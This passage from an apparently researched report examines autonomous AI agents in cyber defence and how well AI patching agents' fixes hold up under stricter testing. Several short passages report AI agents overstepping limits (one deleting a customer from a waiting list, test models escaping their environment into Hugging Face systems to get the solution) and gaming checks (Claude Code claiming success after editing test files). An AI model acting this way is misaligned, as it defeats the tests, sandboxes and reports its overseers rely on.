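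Much of this is still a plan. Automated scanning of British networks exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC has set no timeline. CPO Magazine calls the plan vague so far.

The doubters Computer Weekly quotes all work for security companies. Michael Adjej of Illumio expects old infrastructure and slow patching schedules to keep defence from running at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks whether anyone will act on the findings of a large-scale scanner. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says that most organisations breached today failed at basics such as strong passwords, rather than falling to sophisticated AI-driven attacks. Adjej's objection does the most damage to the speed argument, because an agent that prepares a patch in a minute saves little time if the organisation changes its live systems only once a month.

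The plan is easier to reconcile with Chismon's blog post than it first appears, because the NCSC says that some of the functions need significant research. Chismon says the agency will soon publish a research agenda. The national scale is a separate worry, because a national system that blocks a harmless domain by mistake could cut off the whole country's access to it at once, while the same mistake by one company's agent affects only that company's staff.

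### How long a defender can wait

The best test of the speed argument would compare how fast intrusions spread with how long approvals take, but the public figures allow only a rough comparison. In a 2026 poll, ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, asked respondents how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* gives early results.

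| What the figure describes | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A breach, in the fastest cases | 30 seconds | deSousa, quoted by Witts |
| Phishing activity growing from 10 targeted users to 3,000 | 85 minutes | Microsoft |
| Halting an AI system | Up to 60 minutes for 32 percent of respondents, longer for 7 percent, unknown to 56 percent | ISACA |

None of these measures how long it takes to approve an action. Halting a system and approving an action both require reaching someone with the authority to decide, but an analyst on duty can approve a request with one click.

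The phishing figures can still show how much a delay might matter. If the activity grew at a steady rate, the number of targeted users doubled about every ten minutes. That number would grow by about 14 percent if an analyst took two minutes to approve a block, and more than sevenfold if the analyst took half an hour. Presumably only some of the targeted users fell for the attack. A staffed night shift might do nearly as well as an autonomous agent against this kind of attack, but no approval process would be fast enough to stop a thirty-second breach.

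By late September 2026, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The speed argument may have grown stronger since. In December, Haigh warned in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation.

### When the defence causes the outage

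Defensive automation caused widespread damage before it used language models. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty automatic update to Windows computers running its protection software. The update made the software read outside its permitted memory, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected 8.5 million devices, including machines at airlines and hospitals.

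CrowdStrike's review found that an automatic validator had passed the update because of a bug in the validator, which is a false acceptance by an execution gate. The company had also sent the update to all its customers without trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Someone who can halt an agent within an hour could still be too late to prevent damage on this scale.

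Two incidents in 2026 involved agents, though neither agent was a defensive tool. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned about an agent that found an unintended way to complete its user's request. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the agent removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it.

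The other incident happened during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, to get the solution to the test. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

In both incidents, an agent pursued its assigned goal in a way nobody had approved. A defensive agent told to stop an intruder could do the same, for example by shutting down a service the business needs. Two incidents are too few to tell how likely that is, but they are a good reason to limit what the agent can do as well as state its goal clearly.

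### Approving a rule in advance

Operators can let an agent take some actions on its own and require human approval for others. The guidance on opportunities for AI limits autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. It also describes a future in which AI runs several playbooks, or prepared sequences of response steps, at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) reports similar advice from security leaders, who would automate reversible, high-volume tasks and keep human approval for riskier ones.

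Australian government policy also allows this. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* accepts either a human in the loop, who approves actions before they happen, or a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and can step in. A human on the loop can help only if they can stop the agent in time. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access. It also suggests they may want to run early experiments in office hours before letting agents work overnight. ISACA's poll suggests many organisations don't yet know whether they could stop an agent in time.

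The guidance on opportunities appears to contradict itself unless approval given in advance counts as human approval. It calls for human approval of "state-changing actions", and disabling an account changes the state of a system. Read literally, this would require a person to approve every containment action as it came up, leaving little to preapprove.

There is a good argument for letting an agent act under a rule that a person approved in advance. Suppose a security manager writes a rule that an agent may isolate any office laptop on which a particular detector finds ransomware. She has time to consult the people who use the laptops, and she is accountable for the rule. An analyst who approves the same action at three in the morning sees the particular case but may give it only a few seconds' thought. The manager's decision could easily be the better one, provided the case is like those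 she had in mind when she wrote the rule.

Suppose the manager also lets the agent disable any office account after a suspicious sign-in. Each action is narrow, preapproved and reversible. Then the company moves to a new sign-in service, and the detector mistakes the first sign-ins of 2,000 employees for an attack. The agent disables all 2,000 accounts without exceeding its authority. This locks out even the analysts who would normally restore the accounts. The manager had accepted the risk of wrongly disabling one account, but she had not considered the risk of disabling them all.

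A limit on how many accounts the agent can disable would help here, like the limit of five workstations per incident in Zeltser's sample row. With a limit of five accounts an hour, the agent would disable five and ask a person about the sixth. Sending unclear cases to a person, as the telecoms platform does, would not help, because the manager's rule clearly allows all 2,000 requests.

The same limit would hold the agent back in a real attack on 200 accounts, when its speed would be most useful. If the agent can't reliably tell the two situations apart, a cleverer rule won't solve the problem, and the manager has to choose which mistake she would rather risk. Exempting the analysts' accounts would at least let them reverse a mistake, but it would also prevent the agent from stopping an attacker who took over one of those accounts.

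The Five Eyes agencies describe another unforeseen case. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to its computers' files so that it can install patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it installs the patch and deletes the logs. The organisation had meant to approve patching, but the access it granted covered much more. A rule that allowed only the installation of approved patches would have blocked the deletion. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

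They also warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, because the agent may then act on an approval that no longer applies. They recommend checking each request as it comes. But this doesn't help if the rule itself is outdated. In the example of the 2,000 accounts, the rule was reasonable until the company changed its sign-in service. Reviewing the agent's standing rules before the change could have prompted the manager to suspend this one for the day.

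## Whether a patch that passes the checks is correct

Defenders can test a patch before anyone depends on it, but they can seldom do the same with a containment action. The system usually applies the patch, builds the program, replays the proof of vulnerability (PoV) and runs the project's tests. A patch that passes these checks may still leave the flaw open to other inputs, or change behaviour that no test covers.

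A patch is semantically incorrect if it passes the automatic checks but leaves the flaw in place or breaks the program's intended behaviour. Those checks can't show how common such patches are, so researchers have to read the patches that pass or test them much more thoroughly.

### A crash far from its cause

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent handled CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler translates a Ruby program into bytecode, simpler instructions that a virtual machine runs. The compiler and the virtual machine have to agree on how to pass arguments, the values that a program hands to a function. The compiler puts each argument in its own slot if there are 14 or fewer, but packs them into an array in a single slot if there are 15 or more.

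In one kind of assignment, two extra values take up slots, so the compiler should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. A later line in the compiler uses 14 by mistake. With exactly 13, the compiler leaves the arguments unpacked, but the virtual machine counts 15 and handles them as a packed array. It uses an ordinary value as the array's address and reads memory it shouldn't, so the sanitizer stops the program. The crash report lists only functions in the virtual machine because the compiler has already finished.

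The mruby developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value is an array. The PoV no longer crashes the program, but the patch is wrong in two ways. First, the agent protected only one of the virtual machine's several routines that read arguments, so similar code can still cause the bad read through another. Second, if the first argument is itself an array, the check passes and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole list of arguments. The Ruby program then continues with the wrong values and reports no error.

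Agents often change code close to the crash. Shen and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the GPT-5.6 Sol model on SEC-bench, an earlier set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++. Codex passed 97.3 percent of the tasks, and 81 percent of its patches changed a function named in the crash report. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the bug elsewhere, yet 64 percent of Codex's patches for these tasks still changed a function in the report. A fix near the crash can be correct, but the mruby case shows why replaying the PoV can't confirm this.

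### How often wrong patches get through

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code on 63 AIxCC flaws and had two experts review the patches that passed. They also gave the flaws to a minimal agent from Atlantis that only searches the code and writes patches. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each had three runs per flaw with up to three patches per run.

Claude Code produced patches that passed the checks for 53 flaws, but 20 of those patches were wrong. The minimal agent did so for 57 flaws, and 26 of its patches were wrong. The model charges for both agents came to about $341, while checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks.

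Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot without knowing the program. A patch to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion also depends on neighbouring pixels. A patch to systemd removed an instruction that freed memory, which created a memory leak. When a Java program looped forever, agents often set a fixed limit on the number of repetitions without correcting the loop.

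The more accurate competition systems did better. About 16 percent of Atlantis's submitted patches and about 21 percent of Buttercup's were wrong. Shellphish's Artiphishell had no wrong patches, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its strict filtering and to the flaws it patched. The more accurate systems tested patches against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review its own work. But no experiment separated the effects of these measures, and the systems differed in many other ways.

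Newer models have improved the results for simple agents. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of four agent frameworks and five models on the same 63 flaws. Each agent had up to three attempts per flaw and received the error output after a failure. The team reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

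The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. About 20 percent of their passing patches were wrong, down from 38 percent. The actual improvement may be larger, because the 2025 result pooled three runs and each 2026 combination had only one, but single runs also make small differences between the ten combinations unreliable. For the weakest combination, about 40 percent of the passing patches were wrong, so not all the newer models did better on this measure.

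Team Atlanta found 145 wrong patches in total and sorted them by type, with some patches counted under more than one:

| What was wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| The patch changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| It treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| It addressed the right defect with too weak a check | 28 |
| It used an unsuitable function or data type | 15 |
| It chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
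| Reviewers disagreed about whether it was correct | 4 |

For one Wireshark flaw, for example, many agents wrote patches that still relied on a packet length the sender controls. These patches would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know where the length came from.

### PatchBench

Shen and colleagues built a harder test, PatchBench, with 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, as in mruby. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. To stop agents from reproducing fixes seen in training, Shen and colleagues moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. Among the three agents they checked for this on PatchBench, no more than 1.4 percent of the patches resembled the original fix.

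For every task, they also prepared a reference patch by hand and used it to test the agents' work:

1. A fuzzer starts from the original PoV and follows its path through the program, branching off at various points. A second fuzzer explores more widely. Each runs for ten minutes.
2. If an input crashes the vulnerable program but not the one with the reference patch, it counts as a variant of the PoV. If it crashes neither, it counts as a normal input.
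3. The agent's patch has to stop the original PoV and every variant.
4. On normal inputs, the patched program must not produce any sanitizer errors, and its output has to match that of the program with the reference patch. It also has to pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

Shen and colleagues ran 11 agents on these tasks. The results below include the three best agents, two others that show how the ranking changed, and the average for all 11. OpenHands is an open-source agent framework.

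| Agent and model | Stopped the original PoV | Also stopped the variants | Also preserved normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

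Testing patches against a single PoV made the agents look almost twice as good as they were. It also gave a misleading ranking, because GPT-5 nearly matched the leaders on the first test but finished below Gemini 3.5 Flash on the last. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its final score only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

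### Why the rates differ

The headline figures use different denominators. The 38 percent for Claude Code is a share of the flaws for which it had a passing patch, while Codex's 59.2 percent is a share of all the PatchBench tasks. The 16 to 21 percent for Atlantis and Buttercup is a share of the patches they submitted during the competition. Most of the results can be put on the same basis, but PatchBench requires one more figure. Shen and colleagues reviewed the Codex patches that passed all their checks and found that 7.1 percent still left part of the cause unfixed.

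| Test | Wrong, as a share of patches that passed the first gate | Correct, as a share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on AIxCC flaws, 2025 | 38% | 52% |
| Minimal agent on AIxCC flaws, 2025 | 46% | 49% |
| Weakest combination on AIxCC flaws, 2026 | about 40% | about 57% |
| Best combinations on AIxCC flaws, 2026 | about 20% | about 71% |
| Codex on PatchBench, 2026 | about 43% | about 55% |

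Codex used a newer model than any of the others, so its high rate of wrong patches is probably due to the tasks. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that a patch near the crash was unlikely to fix properly, whereas many of the AIxCC flaws were textbook mistakes whose cause was clear from the crash report and the nearby code. The first gate was also weaker in PatchBench. It used only a single PoV, while the AIxCC tests also ran the project's test suite, which would have rejected some of Codex's wrong patches.

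A maintainer can't use these rates to predict how many wrong patches to expect in an ordinary project, because the flaws weren't drawn at random from real bug reports. But even when the best agents worked on fairly easy flaws, about one in five of the patches that passed the usual checks was wrong, so it is hard to argue that those checks are enough on their own.

### The 1Password study

The best-known figures for complex flaws come from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password. They chose six serious flaws in well-known software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. The official fix for each had changed several files, functions or paths through the code. All six flaws became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes in training.

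1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to patch every flaw 540 times, 20 for each combination of three working modes and nine prompts. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 resulting patches because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

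| Outcome | Share of the 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the last group left the flaw open. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, only 2.3 percent of all the patches fixed the original flaw but added a new security problem, and another 2.2 percent added a new problem without fixing the original flaw.

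The 26 percent is an average across different conditions. Some prompts gave the model incorrect guidance about the cause or the fix, to imitate a mistaken developer or tool. The rate was 31 percent with correct guidance and 15 percent with incorrect guidance. The percentages also cover all attempts, including patches the usual gate would have rejected, so they don't measure how often a gate accepts a wrong patch.

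Wheeler's OpenSSF guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises a critical review that Trail of Bits published in September. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Of the 3,067 patches Trail of Bits counted, 2,634 (86 percent) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Trail of Bits warns that this figure greatly overstates how often the patches repaired the vulnerability.

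The two sets of figures are more consistent than they seem. A replayed PoV tests roughly whether a patch blocks the supplied exploit, and 1Password judged that 46 percent of its patches fully fixed the flaw, with or without side effects. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different numbers of patches, but PatchBench found a similar gap.

Trail of Bits and 1Password both have an interest in the argument. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a programme that uses models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The programme produced 64 pull requests in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). 1Password's paper criticises two of the programme's patches. All three of the paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, according to Hussain's *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026). Hussain,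 who also used to work at Trail of Bits, points out arithmetic errors in the paper and objects to its claim that very little earlier research existed.

Two other weaknesses matter more for the 26 percent. First, models did most of the grading. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the results because the two models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed, but they could have missed mistakes that both models made. Second, the thousands of patches covered only six flaws. The result can be precise for those six and still be weak evidence about other complex flaws, especially since the success rate varied widely among the six.

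The study also lacks a comparison with human developers, a criticism flyingpenguin makes in *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*. Human developers make the same kinds of mistake. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines flaws that took more than one patch to fix. The developers' first patch for one of them, CVE-2018-7191, introduced a new vulnerability, which they had to correct with a second patch. Shen and colleagues found a commit to Skia, a graphics library, that a public dataset lists as a security fix. The commit had only changed how the test harness read its input, so the PoV stopped working but the flaw remained. These cases don't show how often people get fixes wrong, and without that rate it's impossible to tell whether 26 percent is worse than a developer would manage on the same six flaws.

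More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw in the study were still fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, both models often altered certain characters in the input before it reached an unsafe component, when the correct fix was to replace the component. A patch like this could fail as soon as someone found an input it didn't cover.

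### Stronger tests

The most direct way to improve the gate is to replay more PoVs. *P2Patch* (2026) tested repairs by looking for other inputs that triggered the same flaw. In 41 percent of runs, a patch that had blocked its original PoV later failed against another one. In PatchBench, 81 Codex patches stopped the original PoV but failed a later check. Of these, 41 were too narrow, adding a local check that covered the reported crash but missed other routes to the flaw.

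PatchBench shows roughly how much each extra check helps. The counts below are based on the assumption that every patch that failed a check was wrong. They also include the 7.1 percent of patches passing every check that reviewers found to be wrong.

| Gate | Codex patches that pass, out of 213 | Wrong patches among them |
|---|---|---|
| The original PoV | 207 | 90 (43%) |
| The original PoV and its variants | 174 | 57 (33%) |
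| The same, plus all the checks on normal behaviour | 126 | 9 (7%) |

Adding variants removes 33 wrong patches, and the checks on normal behaviour remove another 48. More PoVs are clearly useful, but this agent's larger problem was patches that stopped the crashes and also changed the program in some other way.

A fuzzer that started from the PoV's own path found a median of 33 new variants per flaw, while one that searched more widely found four. Many projects already run the wider kind, so they may have to add a new tool to get most of the benefit.

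Fuzzing can also continue after the system applies the patch. Artiphishell did this, so it could find crashes that no earlier PoV had caused. But a fuzzer mainly detects crashes, and the faulty libavif patch produced wrong colours without causing one. Meta (2025) addressed this in AutoPatchBench, a benchmark that uses fuzzing and also compares the program's internal state under the model's patch with its state under a verified fix. Shen and colleagues object that comparing the state inside individual functions can reject good patches, because two programs may reach the same correct answer by different steps. They instead compare only the program's final output, such as a decoded value or a finished file.

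Comparing outputs catches mistakes that crash tests and unit tests miss. In assimp, a library for importing 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop, which stopped a memory overflow but changed the number of faces in the resulting model. When the researchers left out the comparison, the agents' average score rose by 8.1 percentage points, all of it from patches that had failed only that check. The researchers read the 18 Codex patches in this group and found that all were wrong.

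PatchBench compares each patch with a reference fix, but a defender who already had one wouldn't need the agent. PatchBench also uses the reference fix to distinguish crashes caused by the flaw from those caused by other bugs. A defender can instead compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, as Shen and colleagues suggest. This would work well for the image viewer in the earlier example, since ordinary photographs should look the same before and after the repair.

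Comparing the patched version's output with the old version's would give the wrong answer for mruby. The old version silently mishandles some Ruby programs that don't crash, and so does the version with the agent's patch. The developers' fix makes those programs run correctly, which changes their output. For these programs, the comparison would therefore flag the correct patch and miss the wrong one. A difference in output is a good reason for a person to look at the patch, but not a safe reason to reject it automatically.

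Another option is to write down the expected behaviour before writing the patch. In *EviRepair* (2026), one group of agents works out which inputs the repaired program must block and which legitimate inputs it must still accept. The system accepts a patch only if it meets both requirements. A manual review in *ContraFix* (2026) offers some support for testing both. It found 77 wrong patches among those that had passed a benchmark's checks, of which 44 were incomplete and 33 broke normal behaviour. EviRepair's weakness is that a model also writes the requirements. If the agents had misunderstood the mruby flaw, they could have required the patch to preserve the wrong behaviour.

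Any stricter check will also reject some good patches. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports that five tests had failed valid fixes and had to be corrected.

### A model as judge, and a choice of patches

A model can read a patch and consider what the programmer probably wanted, which a replayed PoV can't do. Atlantis, Artiphishell and FuzzingBrain all had a model judge some of their patches. However, as with CodeMender, the judge may share the patch writer's mistake, and 1Password's trouble with models grading their own work is another reason not to rely on it. When 1Password asked Anthropic for comments, Anthropic recommended checks that run the program over checks that only inspect the code, with human experts making the final decision.

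Judging may be easier when the model has several patches to compare. Team Atlanta collected patches from different agents, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and asked another agent to choose the one most likely to be correct. They tested groups of three to ten. On flaws where at least one agent had produced a wrong patch, the selected patches nearly always had a higher rate of correctness than any single agent's, and otherwise tied with the best agent's. Groups larger than three cost more but brought no reliable improvement.

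According to the team, the contrast helps because a patch that fixes the cause cleanly tends to stand out beside one that adds redundant checks or changes unrelated code.

Selection can't help if every candidate is wrong, and the agents' mistakes do overlap. The 145 wrong patches were concentrated in 34 of the 63 flaws, an average of more than four each. If they had been spread at random, about 58 flaws would have had at least one. Many agents evidently fail on the same flaws, so a group of agents is less useful than it would be if their mistakes were independent. The other 29 flaws had no wrong patches, so selection was unnecessary for them.

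### What a proof adds

All the tests so far run the program on a limited set of inputs. Even after 20 minutes of fuzzing and several kinds of comparison, some of the patches that PatchBench accepted were wrong, because no test input exercised the part of the program they had damaged. Shen and colleagues suggest using symbolic execution to generate inputs that reach the code an agent has changed. This would cover some of the code that the current tests miss, but it would still check only individual inputs.

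Formal verification doesn't have this limit. A verifier turns the program and its specification into logical statements, then tries to prove that the program can never break the specification. The proof doesn't rely on trusting whoever wrote the code. A model could even write the proof, because a separate checker checks each step and rejects the proof if any is invalid. This makes verification a natural execution gate for a model's work, and the model can use any method to find a solution.

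The Linux kernel has a gate of this kind for eBPF programs, which are small programs that filter network traffic or monitor the system. Before the kernel loads one, a verifier analyses the possible paths through it. The kernel loads the program only if the verifier can establish that it will finish and will access only memory it is allowed to use. The same rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the program. Like other gates, the verifier rejects some harmless programs because it can't establish that they are safe. It also has no information about which traffic a filter should block, so a filter that blocks the wrong traffic can pass.

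A patch can likewise meet its specification and still be wrong. If the specification requires only that the image viewer never write outside its memory, a patch that makes the viewer refuse every file would satisfy it. In mruby, an agent could add checks to all the routines that read arguments, and a verifier could then prove that none of them reads memory it shouldn't, but Ruby programs would still sometimes receive the wrong arguments. To rule that out, the specification would have to require that each function receive exactly the arguments the program passed to it, which involves both the compiler and the virtual machine. Anyone who thought to specify this would already understand much of the bug.

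A specification can instead require the patched program to behave exactly like the original, except on inputs that trigger the flaw. Nobody then has to describe what the whole program should do, but the rule excludes fixes like the one the mruby developers made, which correctly changed the result for some inputs that hadn't crashed the program. Shen and colleagues considered SPIDER and VeriBin, two earlier methods for checking that a patch is safe, and found their conditions too restrictive for valid security patches.

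Compilers can guarantee a single property with less work than a proof requires, as with the bounds checks that CodeMender had the compiler add to libwebp. These checks run while the program runs and stop it when it tries to go outside the permitted memory. They don't prove beforehand that the program will never fail, but nobody has to write a full specification of an image library to use them.

For larger properties, someone still has to decide what the program should do. If a model misdiagnoses a flaw and then writes both the patch and the specification, the proof may succeed because both contain the same mistake. A person who knows the project could catch the mistake by reading the specification, which may be only a few lines long for a narrow property.

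## What limits cost in finding and fixing bugs

Stricter execution gates let fewer wrong patches through, but they also discard some correct proposals. A gate can also rule out a whole kind of work because it has no way to check it. Process limits, which restrict how the model works, do harm earlier if the model would have made better proposals without them.

### Four ways to organise the same repair

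Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on process limits in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*. They tested four designs on 19 AIxCC flaws in Java projects, giving each design the source code, the code change that introduced the flaw, a working PoV and the functional tests.

The most restricted design is a fixed workflow in which ordinary code uses mainly the crash report to pick out functions that look relevant, and the model rewrites them. The system then builds and tests the result. If that fails, it repeats the same steps with the error report added. In the single-agent design, the model chooses its own next step but has only a short list of tools for searching, editing and testing. The multi-agent design divides the job among specialist agents that fetch code, diagnose the cause, plan the fix, write it, test it and review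 failures, much as Buttercup does. The fourth design is Claude Code, which can run any command and often wrote its own scripts to search the code.

The table shows how many flaws each design repaired with GPT-5 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also shows the median number of tokens used, which are the word fragments AI companies charge for. The medians are calculated from the results for individual flaws and cover only successful repairs with Sonnet 4.5.

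| Design | Repaired with GPT-5 | Repaired with Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens per repair | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 37,000 | 12 minutes |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 95,000 | 9 minutes |
| Multi-agent | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 111,000 | 8 minutes |
| Claude Code | – | 16 of 19 | 179,000 | 6 minutes |

Claude Code repaired the most flaws and typically used the most tokens. Its token use was also the most predictable, never exceeding 367,000 on a successful repair. The single agent with the same model used more than two million tokens on each of two flaws, which raised its average to about 498,000 per repair, more than twice Claude Code's 213,000. Claude Code therefore used more tokens on easy flaws, but not necessarily over a whole batch.

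Xu and colleagues suggest that custom tools and planned steps make a system too rigid. In the image viewer from the earlier examples, the right place to check the width might be the function that reads the file's header. That function finishes before the viewer crashes, so the crash report doesn't list it. A fixed workflow that relies on the report may never show the model the code it needs to change, but an agent that chooses its own steps can search for it.

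All four designs faced the same final test, so the result favours giving the model more freedom before the gate, not removing the gate. An agent with this much freedom needs a gate that it can't edit. Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws, but three of its patches failed when the researchers ran the full tests themselves, either because the program no longer passed or because the agent had changed the test files.

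However, Claude Code's lead over the single agent is small. With the same model, it repaired five flaws that the single agent missed, and missed two that the single agent repaired. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 45 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues also built their own versions of the three restricted designs, and a better version of one might have performed better against a mature commercial product.

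A patch counted as successful if it stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests, but these checks alone can rank agents wrongly. In the earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, the minimal agent from Atlantis produced passing patches for more flaws than Claude Code did, but correct patches for fewer.

All six combinations of a restricted design and a model repaired a flaw in ZooKeeper, a Java service that coordinates groups of servers, but Claude Code did not. It treated its first change as sufficient and stopped before it had tried every PoV. A process limit requiring the agent to run all the PoVs before finishing would have restricted it only slightly and might have led to a successful repair.

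### When structure helps a patching agent

Designers often add structure to solve a particular problem. In Atlantis, the agent MultiRetrieval, which is the minimal agent that Zhang and colleagues tested against Claude Code, sometimes reached the model's limit on input length before producing a valid patch. Kim and colleagues report that they designed another agent, Prism, to avoid this by dividing the work among an analysis team, a patching team and an evaluation team, which pass on only the information the others need.

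*Prism* (2026), a later paper about that agent, reports that the agent fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws, 27 to 70 percentage points more than the systems it was compared with. For 21 of the flaws, the code that needed fixing did not appear in the crash report's list of functions. The agent fixed 13 of these, at least 24 percentage points more than the other systems. The fixed workflow should struggle most with these cases, so the result is good evidence that a restricted design can still search widely.

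Prism's advantage over the simpler agent, MultiRetrieval, is less clear. In the PatchIsland experiments by Kim and colleagues, both agents repaired 84 of the 92 flaws over five runs. Running a simple agent several times may achieve as much as a more elaborate division of labour, at least when a PoV and a set of tests decide which patches are accepted.

The choice of model can matter more than either. When Team Atlanta compared ten combinations of agent frameworks and models on the AIxCC flaws, changing the framework usually changed the result by only a few patches. The clearest improvement came from replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. GitHub's Copilot, running another company's model, often did better than that company's own agent. All the frameworks were general coding agents that searched the code freely, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse a fixed workflow would have done.

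Strict steps may also work better with some models than with others. Among the restricted designs that Xu and colleagues compared, the multi-agent design did best with GPT-5 and worst with Sonnet 4.5. A team that tunes its steps to one model may have to retune them when it switches models.

### What models added behind a strict gate

AIxCC gives some idea of how much a model can achieve when every finding has to pass a strict check. The baseline is Zhang and colleagues' test of plain fuzzing, which found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C. The C result probably overstates how well fuzzing works. Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd contained 21 of the 40 C flaws, and the organisers had made most of those 21 easy for a fuzzer to find in order to test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

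Six finalists improved on plain fuzzing. Together they found 22 flaws that it had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java, and 15 of these were in delta scans. Some of the flaws lay behind indirect calls, where the program picks which function to call at run time, so the route to the flaw is hard to see in the source code.

In other cases, the right input was hard to produce. For example, it had to be a well-formed PDF form or spreadsheet, or it had to pass an arithmetic check that gave a fuzzer no feedback on whether its guesses were getting closer.

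Results from Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain support the view that the models made the difference. These systems searched for flaws mostly with ordinary fuzzing and model-based components, and each found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Each of these flaws had to crash the program before it counted, so this check did not prevent the models from contributing.

The same was partly true of patches. The seven finalists together correctly repaired 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor MultiRetrieval repaired correctly in Zhang and colleagues' test, even though those two agents received every PoV. But the two agents correctly repaired nine flaws that none of the finalists did. Most of the finalists had patching agents of similar ability, so something else in their systems probably prevented these repairs.

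Some systems missed repairs because they would not start one without a proof of vulnerability (PoV), and they had none. Time limits also prevented repairs. Atlantis failed to patch one Wireshark flaw because building the program took up most of the 30 minutes it allowed for each flaw. MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's agents, could repair the same flaw when it ran alone. The limit was still reasonable for a system that had to handle dozens of challenges at once.

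### Good findings that the checks reject

Some finalists triggered a flaw and then discarded the evidence. The simplest example is the systemd flaw that causes a crash only on the second run, so a system that replayed the input once saw no crash. More replays would reduce this kind of error, but they take longer. Suppose an input crashes a program in one run out of five, at random. A system that replays it once will discard it 80 percent of the time. With ten replays, the chance of seeing no crash falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

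A system can also produce an input that triggers a real flaw and still reject it because its sanitizer checks for a different kind of error. One planted flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, was an integer overflow. The sanitizer most systems relied on detects bad memory accesses but not integer overflows. Several teams had included another common sanitizer that does detect them, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

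Even a finding that passes the crash test can disappear when the system removes duplicates. The five flaws in one long shadowsocks-libev function differed only in the line where they occurred, so systems that grouped crashes by function counted them as one. Grouping by line would have separated them, but it would also count a single flaw several times if it crashed the program in more than one place.

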